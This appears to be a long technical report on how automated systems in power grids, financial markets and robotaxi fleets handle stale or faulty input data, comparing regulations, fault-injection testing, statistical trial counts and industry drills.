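NERC's standard TOP-010 applies to the companies that run transmission lines and balance supply with demand, and IRO-018 applies to the coordinators who oversee whole regions. Both require procedures for the quality of real-time data, including criteria for judging the data, a way to show its quality to operators, and steps for resolving problems with whoever supplies it. The companies choose the criteria. NERC's guidance suggests checking for values that fall outside a set range or haven't updated within a set time, but doesn't specify the time.

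Both standards also require a monitor that notifies operators when their alarm software fails. FirstEnergy's control room lacked such a warning in August 2003.

BAL-005 covers the area control error, the figure that automatic controllers use to raise or lower generation. Systems must be designed to collect the data for calculating it at least every six seconds. If an operator can't calculate the error for more than 30 minutes in a row, it must tell its regional coordinator within 45 minutes of when the problem started. Frequency meters must be accurate to 0.001 Hz and available 99.95% of the year, and the system that calculates the error must be available 99.5% of the year.

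The standard also requires that operators see quality flags marking missing or invalid inputs. The operator decides how to respond to a flagged input, and the standard doesn't require the controller to take any action, such as holding the last value, using a substitute or suspending control.

Neither the 99.5% availability requirement nor the 30-minute rule would have caught the January 2019 failure in Germany, when a TenneT reading froze for 44 hours. TenneT's controller kept calculating the whole time, so it would have counted as fully available, and the 30-minute rule would never have applied. Even if the freeze had counted as an outage, 99.5% availability allows about 44 hours of outage a year.

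Neighbouring operators must also take their readings for each shared line from a common source and be able to compare hourly totals from a synchronized source, a requirement that would have been more useful in the German case. If a shared meter is wrong, one area generates too much and the other too little by the same amount, so the frequency stays steady although the flow between them is wrong. In the German case a telecom line failed, so one side could have lost a shared meter's signal while the other still received it. The errors would not then have cancelled, but the hourly totals would have differed by hundreds of megawatt-hours, and operators who compared them promptly could have found the fault much sooner.

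Europe's equivalent is Regulation (EU) 2017/1485, a guideline on operating transmission systems. It requires each operator to monitor the quality of its control error in real time, act when the calculation is wrong, and compare the error with reference values at least once a year. It sets no age limit for readings, so operators chose their own triggers for the frozen-value alarms they added after the 2019 failure. If an operator's essential monitoring or control tools are unavailable for more than 30 minutes, the guideline classes its grid as in an emergency state, and the operator must inform all the others. This warns neighbours that they may need to help, though again, tools that keep running on wrong data don't trigger it.

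### Rules for markets

The SEC, the US securities regulator, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker chooses the limits, reviews the controls at least once a year, and has its chief executive certify them.

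The rule sets no limit on the age of price data. A price check compares an order's price with a reference price. If both come from the same frozen feed, an order at an outdated price passes. The broker can prevent this by taking the reference price from a separate feed, but the rule doesn't specifically require it.

The first penalty under the rule shows why a specification has to name who receives a warning. On 1 August 2012, old program code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Before the market opened that day, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, according to the SEC's 2013 order. The firm hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Old code caused this failure, but a warning about stale prices could go unread in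 the same way.

The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, covers more of the five parts. Its best-known requirement is the "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on every trading venue. Firms must also monitor their trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. If a strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated staff member turns it back on. The firm sets that number, along with its limits on prices, order sizes and message volumes.

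The kill functionality depends on a working connection to the venue. A companion regulation for exchanges, 2017/584, largely addresses this by requiring a venue to be able to cancel a firm's orders at the firm's request when the firm cannot do so itself for technical reasons.

EU firms that sign market-making agreements must quote for at least half of the trading day, but Delegated Regulation 2017/578 releases a firm from this duty when a technical problem, such as a data feed failure, prevents prudent risk management. If a feed that most firms use fails, this exemption could allow a mass withdrawal like the one in May 2010.

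US exchanges deal with mass withdrawals by pausing trading for everyone. Under rules introduced after the 2010 crash, each share has a price band around its recent average, typically 5% either way for the largest shares. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, all exchanges pause trading in that share for five minutes. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 index pauses the whole market for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day. Price movements trigger these pauses, so a frozen feed showing unchanged prices would not.

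### Fixed numbers or chosen thresholds

| Rule | Numbers it fixes | What the operator chooses | Many machines failing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | None | When, where and how to stop | No |
| ISO 26262 | None for the time allowed | The time allowed for each hazard | Shared faults inside one car |
| UN driving rules | Few; they rely on a safety case | How to stop and where | Depends on the safety case |
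| California's 2026 rules | 30 seconds to answer, 2 minutes to direct cars out | How a car reaches a safe stop | Reports of simultaneous immobilizations; limits on fleets |
| TOP-010 and IRO-018 | None for data quality | Criteria for bad data | No |
| BAL-005 | 6-second readings, notice within 45 minutes | Response to a flagged input | Common source for neighbours |
| EU grid guideline | Emergency state after 30 minutes | Checks on data quality | Operators inform one another |
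| Rule 15c3-5 | None | Price, size and credit limits | No |
| EU algorithmic trading standard | Alerts within 5 seconds | Price, size and repetition limits | One firm's orders on all venues |
| US price bands | 15 seconds, then a 5-minute pause | Nothing | All firms pause together |

None of these rules sets a maximum age for the data an agent acts on. The closest is the six-second rate in BAL-005, which governs how often a system collects readings, not how old they can be.

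Outcome-based rules set the result an operator must achieve and leave the method open. The main argument for them is that the right time limit depends on the machine and the situation. A limit of 0.5 seconds would be too short for a grid controller that sends commands every four seconds and too long for a market maker whose rivals react in microseconds. Even for one car, the deadline in the braking example falls from 1.5 to 0.3 seconds when its speed rises from 20 to 25 metres per second. A fixed limit would have to suit the worst case and so cause needless stops the rest of the time.

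Rules that prescribe a specific method also become outdated. An earlier version of BAL-005 required a redundant frequency meter that took over automatically. The current version keeps the 99.95% availability target but lets operators decide how to meet it. The CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, proposed detailed rules for automated trading in 2015, including a requirement to be able to cancel all orders. It withdrew them in 2020 in favour of three general principles for exchanges.

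Fixed limits are easier to enforce than safety cases. An inspector can check from a phone log whether a company answered within 30 seconds, but judging a safety case takes expertise and access to the company's data. Fixed limits also help organisations that have to work together, and they let a driver who may have to take over know how long the car will wait. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds before the car begins stopping by itself.

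The best argument for fixed limits is that operators may otherwise choose thresholds that suit themselves. In the earlier market example, a firm should pause when the chance of bad data exceeded 2% if it counted only its own losses, but 51% if it counted everyone's. A taxi company has a similar conflict of interest when its stopped car mainly delays other people. California's rules roughly follow this logic, setting numerical limits where delay harms firefighters and other road users and leaving the car's own braking to engineers. However, fixed limits can be set on the wrong measure, as the availability targets in Germany would have been.

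A rule can also combine the two approaches by letting the operator choose the limit but requiring it to publish and justify that limit and report each time the system exceeds it. California could do this by asking companies to state, in the safety cases they must now prepare, the oldest data on which a car may act at each speed. The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, area, speed or weather conditions, so it can penalize a company without suspending its permit.

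Limits for individual machines don't prevent a joint failure, however well operators choose them, because every car in a fleet can follow its own rules while together they block a city. A specification can instead apply to the whole fleet:

G (share of the fleet stopped in traffic lanes ≤ 5%)

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area in December 2025, so the limit would be 41. A single car can't detect whether the fleet is near the limit, so the company would have to monitor the total and act early, for example by keeping other cars out of the area and directing those with free kerb space to park.

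## How fallback behaviour is tested

A company that promises to keep fewer than 5% of its cars stopped in traffic lanes needs to test whether it can, ideally before the next power cut. Real input failures are too rare to learn from quickly, so engineers cause them on purpose and record how the system responds, a method called fault injection. Most published results come from driving systems tested in simulation. In markets and power grids, the tests are mainly drills in which organisations practise switching to backup sites.

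### Injecting a fault

A test program between the data source and the agent interferes with the stream. It can drop or delay messages, freeze a value, replay an old recording, or bias a reading. A thorough test freezes a value in two ways, once with its original timestamp and once with a new timestamp on every repeat, because an age check catches only the first.

Test results also depend on where engineers introduce the fault. If they had tested TenneT's controller by freezing one of its two copied readings, the copies would have diverged and the comparison would have appeared to work. Only freezing the original measurement would have shown that the comparison misses faults that affect both copies.

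Simulation is inexpensive, but Jäger and colleagues found that even a realistic one underestimated the safety margin their robot needed. Hardware-in-the-loop testing is closer to reality because the car's real onboard computer runs the driving software, while a simulator supplies the sensor data and responds to the car's commands. The test therefore includes the computer's own delays. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports results from a test bench of this kind with some of the camera frames dropped. The table shows how often the car succeeded.

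| Frames dropped | Following a vehicle | Taking a sharp bend | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

A test that used only car-following would have missed most of the danger. But these runs measured how well the software drives with missing frames, which isn't quite the same as how well it falls back. If success means completing the manoeuvre, a car that safely gives up on overtaking counts as a failure.

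A fault's start time can matter as much as the situation. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) compared a simulated car with a faulty pedal sensor to the same car without the fault. The system coped with a delayed signal during the first 120 seconds, but the same fault caused unacceptable changes in engine speed between 175 and 375 seconds.

### How the test grid grows

Each test case needs a precise description. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes each one by the type of fault, the condition that starts it, its duration, its severity and the hazard it is expected to cause. The faults start near decision points, to test whether a monitor catches them before recovery becomes impossible. They are all bad route commands, but the same five items can describe sensor faults.

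Testing every combination of fault, duration, starting moment and driving situation soon requires an unmanageable number of runs. The toolkit from Possenti and colleagues contains 94 ways to corrupt a sensor (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), each with four levels of severity, which makes 376 faults. Testing each fault with six durations, five starting moments and 40 driving situations would require 451,200 runs. Yuan and Kurdahi allow 12 minutes for each run on their bench, so one bench would take about ten years to finish. Testing every pair of faults as well would take nearly 2,000 years.

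FaultGene uses a language model to write the tests, which cuts preparation from an estimated 12 hours to 10 minutes for each type of fault. For 20 types and 1,000 runs, the total falls from 440 hours to 203, nearly all of which is spent running the tests. The generated tests are biased toward faults with visible effects, because Yuan and Kurdahi sent back tests without them while training the generator, sometimes asking for a more severe fault. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the failure rate in such tests doesn't show how often the system would fail on the road.

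Engineers can avoid running every cell of the grid by searching it. If longer gaps in the data always do more harm, each run halves the range, so six runs are enough to find a breaking point between 0 and 6.4 seconds to within a tenth of a second. However, a shorter gap can do more harm if it doesn't trigger an alarm. Suppose a monitor declares a camera lost after 1 second without an image. A gap of 1.1 seconds makes the car brake, but a camera that delivers one image every 0.9 seconds never triggers the monitor, and the car can drive on indefinitely with data that is usually stale. Tests should therefore include faults just below every alarm threshold.

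Possenti and colleagues describe two other shortcuts in earlier work. One tool, DriveFI, searches for the most damaging faults, and another, FADE, combines faults that the same weather would cause. For example, heavy rain can affect a camera and a lidar together, so that pair is more worth testing than most of the thousands of others.

### Measuring the fallback

Suppose a test freezes the camera of the car travelling at 20 metres per second with 70 metres of clear road. If the car detects the freeze after 0.6 seconds, engages its brakes 0.3 seconds later, and then needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop, it stops after 4.9 seconds and 58 metres, with 12 metres to spare. The spare distance is worth recording because a car that stops with half a metre to spare also passes, but would fail on a slightly wetter road.

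Testers should measure detection time from the start of the fault, which they know exactly. The toolkit helps by labelling every faulty frame. Average detection time can mislead because it leaves out missed faults. A monitor that detects nine freezes in half a second each and misses the tenth still averages half a second. The share of faults that the monitor detects before the switching deadline is a better measure.

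A fallback can also do harm before or after the system reaches a safe state. For driverless taxis, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) includes unplanned stops of more than 15 minutes and the number of cars that people had to retrieve. The 15-minute threshold would separate the long blockages of December 2025 from the many short ones, whereas the state's two-minute threshold groups them together.

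None of these measures penalizes a car that stops at every brief glitch in its data, so testers also have to count needless fallbacks. The cleanest way to do this is to pair each faulty run with an otherwise identical run without the fault, much as the ShiftGuard experiments paired each harmful change with a harmless one.

The last measure is how the system returns to normal. Many tests end the fault by restoring a clean stream. In a harder and more realistic test, the tester releases the delayed messages all at once and checks whether the agent resumes normal operation while it is still reading old data.

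### How many trials are enough

Suppose a designer wants to show that a fallback fails less than once in 1,000 activations. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.001, this chance falls below 5% at 2,995 trials, so after about 3,000 trials without a failure, the designer can claim a failure rate under 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. In general, the number of trials needed is about 3 divided by the target rate. For a target of 1 in 1,000, one failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials, and two raise it to about 6,300.

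The scores in the driving table are consistent with 240 runs each, so even the score of 100% shows only that the failure rate is below about 1.2%.

A good fallback can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 3,000, a third of the target, it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it needs a true rate of about 1 in 28,000. The trials also have to be independent. If 3,000 trials use only 30 road layouts, and the layout decides whether the fallback works, the designer effectively has 30 trials and can claim only a failure rate under about 10%.

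The result applies only to the mixture of faults in the test. If 2,700 of the 3,000 trials drop data and 300 freeze it, a test with no failures shows only that the failure rate for frozen data is below 1%, which is ten times the target. The test also doesn't cover kinds of fault that nobody injected. If these cause 5% of real activations and the fallback fails in half of them, it fails in 2.5% of all activations, 25 times the target.

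At 12 minutes a run, 3,000 trials on a test bench take 25 days. A software update can change the fallback's behaviour, so strictly the count starts again after each one. Companies probably have to run most of the trials in fast simulation and use bench and road tests to check that the simulation is accurate.

### Why one machine is not enough

A test of one driverless car would have missed the main failure in San Francisco's blackout, because a single car that asks for help gets an answer almost immediately. A test with more cars can miss it too. In the earlier invented example, the assistants could keep up with about 500 cars, so a drill with 400 would show hardly any delay and would not reveal the long queue that forms with 800.

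A trading firm usually tests its program on recorded prices, which don't react when the program stops quoting. Ten firms could each show that pausing protects them, and still leave the market without quotes if they all pause on the same signal. Finding this problem in advance would require simulating all ten programs on the same frozen price feed. No firm has its rivals' programs, so an exchange or a regulator would have to organise the simulation.

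### Exercises for robotaxi operators

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would manage an emergency talk through a scenario. In its February 2026 filing, SFMTA asked the state to require robotaxi companies to take part in these exercises, and in exercises on the road if a city requests them. The requirements would grow with the size of the fleet, and companies would update their emergency plans as they expand. Planners often base exercises on real events, which is one reason the city wants Waymo's records of past stops. The city argues that cooperation should be mandatory because it has found that companies cooperate most when they are waiting for a permit.

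In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Smith and Wansley (2026) propose mandatory simulations to audit each company. They had already made the proposal in October 2025, two months before the blackout (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Companies would have to show that they could cope with blocked roads, lost communications and too few staff. The simulations would test, for example, whether the cars would still work if officers were directing traffic by hand at hundreds of junctions, or if the remote assistants were overwhelmed.

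Their main concern is that people who give up their own cars should be able to leave in an emergency, so they would also require companies to keep enough cars for an evacuation. That requirement conflicts with the city's concern, since a larger fleet sends more requests for help and can block more streets. A useful simulation would have to test both at once, with the whole evacuation fleet on the road and communications failing.

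The demand became more pressing after 4 July 2026, when more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, as KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reported. The mayor asked the state to make companies show through testing and exercises that they are ready before they launch or expand, a request EVwire quoted as "Prove it before you deploy it". Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other big events, including World Cup matches. Those events are evidence of readiness, but the fireworks were also scheduled in advance, and a blackout or an earthquake would come without warning.

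Neither format is ideal for finding out whether requests to the assistants will back up. Talking through a blackout can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but it puts no load on the assistants. Filling a city with stopped cars for practice would cause the harm the exercise is meant to prevent. A company could instead send its assistants 80 simulated requests a minute for twenty minutes while the city's dispatchers call its hotline. No company or city appears to have published the results of such a test.

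### Drills in markets and control rooms

Financial firms have held joint drills for over twenty years. *2025 Securities Industry Business Continuity Test* (2026), from the US trade association SIFMA, describes the drill held on Saturday 25 October 2025. About 100 firms made some 1,100 connections to exchanges and other market organisations and sent scripted test orders, with at least one side of each connection working from a backup site. About 98% of the connections worked.

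That figure is generous, because SIFMA counted a problem as a success if someone fixed it during the test. Firms took part voluntarily, and those that normally run several sites at once didn't have to shut one down. An overall rate can also obscure poor results at individual exchanges. In the 2023 drill run by the Futures Industry Association (FIA), most exchanges had success rates above 90%, but at the worst exchange only half the firms succeeded (FIA, 2024). FIA (2025) counted 44 brokers in the 2024 drill but only seven firms that trade for their own account, although automated trading by such firms supplies many of the market's quotes.

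The futures industry held its 2025 drill on the same October day as the securities firms, and FIA (2025) reported that more than 100 organisations successfully tested the links between their primary and backup sites. CME's long outage began 33 days later. Everyone in a drill knows in advance that the switch will happen, so drills don't test the decision CME faced, which was whether to switch.

In the October 2026 drill, Cboe Futures Exchange planned half an hour between starting its switch and reopening, Euronext planned two and a half hours for its share markets, and Bitnomial planned three hours, according to FIA (2026). Under the earlier rule for how long to wait before switching, an outage would last at most one hour at Cboe's pace and six hours at Bitnomial's, if customers could reconnect in that time.

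These drills test whether messages get through, but none seems to test how firms respond to bad data. An exchange could check this by freezing prices on its test feed and counting the firms that keep quoting. The existing exercise closest to simulating a shared failure took place in November 2025, when 38 clearing houses, which guarantee trades between their members, rehearsed the collapse of a participant they all shared. Mondo Visione's *ESMA Contributes To Global CCP Fire Drill Exercise* (2026) describes it as a test of coordination between countries.

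Grid operators keep backup control centres, and NERC's standard EOP-008 requires them to practise using theirs every year. It is better to start the drill by cutting the link between the main and backup sites while both are running than by shutting down the main site cleanly. A clean shutdown can't test for split-brain, where both sites are in charge at once. In one of the real failures in Dajewski's account, a broken link caused split-brain, and the control system needed a complete restart. In another, the encrypted connection between two control centres stayed up while no data passed through it, so a test that checked only the connection would have passed.

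GridEx, which NERC runs every two years, tests people and plans more than software. The November 2025 exercise simulated cyber and physical attacks. SecurityWeek reported that nearly 50% more organisations took part than in 2023, when there were about 250. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC published the lessons in March 2026, with recommendations from both the main exercise and a tabletop session for executives.

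### The limits of watching

Monitoring software that records every fallback in service captures real faults that nobody thought to inject, but evidence builds up slowly. If a fallback has worked all 200 times it was needed, that record shows only that its failure rate is below about 1.5%. The log also omits faults the system doesn't notice, so it would have been empty during the 44 hours TenneT spent using a frozen reading.

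A second, independent check can estimate how many faults a monitor misses. Suppose a live monitor catches 180 frozen inputs in a year, and a later audit of a sample of recordings finds 50, including 45 that the monitor caught. The monitor's detection rate is then about 90%, and the true total is about 200. This method overestimates the detection rate if the audit and the monitor tend to miss the same faults, which is likely when both rely on the same timestamps.

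Companies can also give the monitor a copy of the live data with a fault added, while the car drives on the real data. This measures detection and false alarms in real traffic without putting anyone at risk. The car doesn't carry out the fallback, though, so companies still have to test the stop in a simulator or on a test track.
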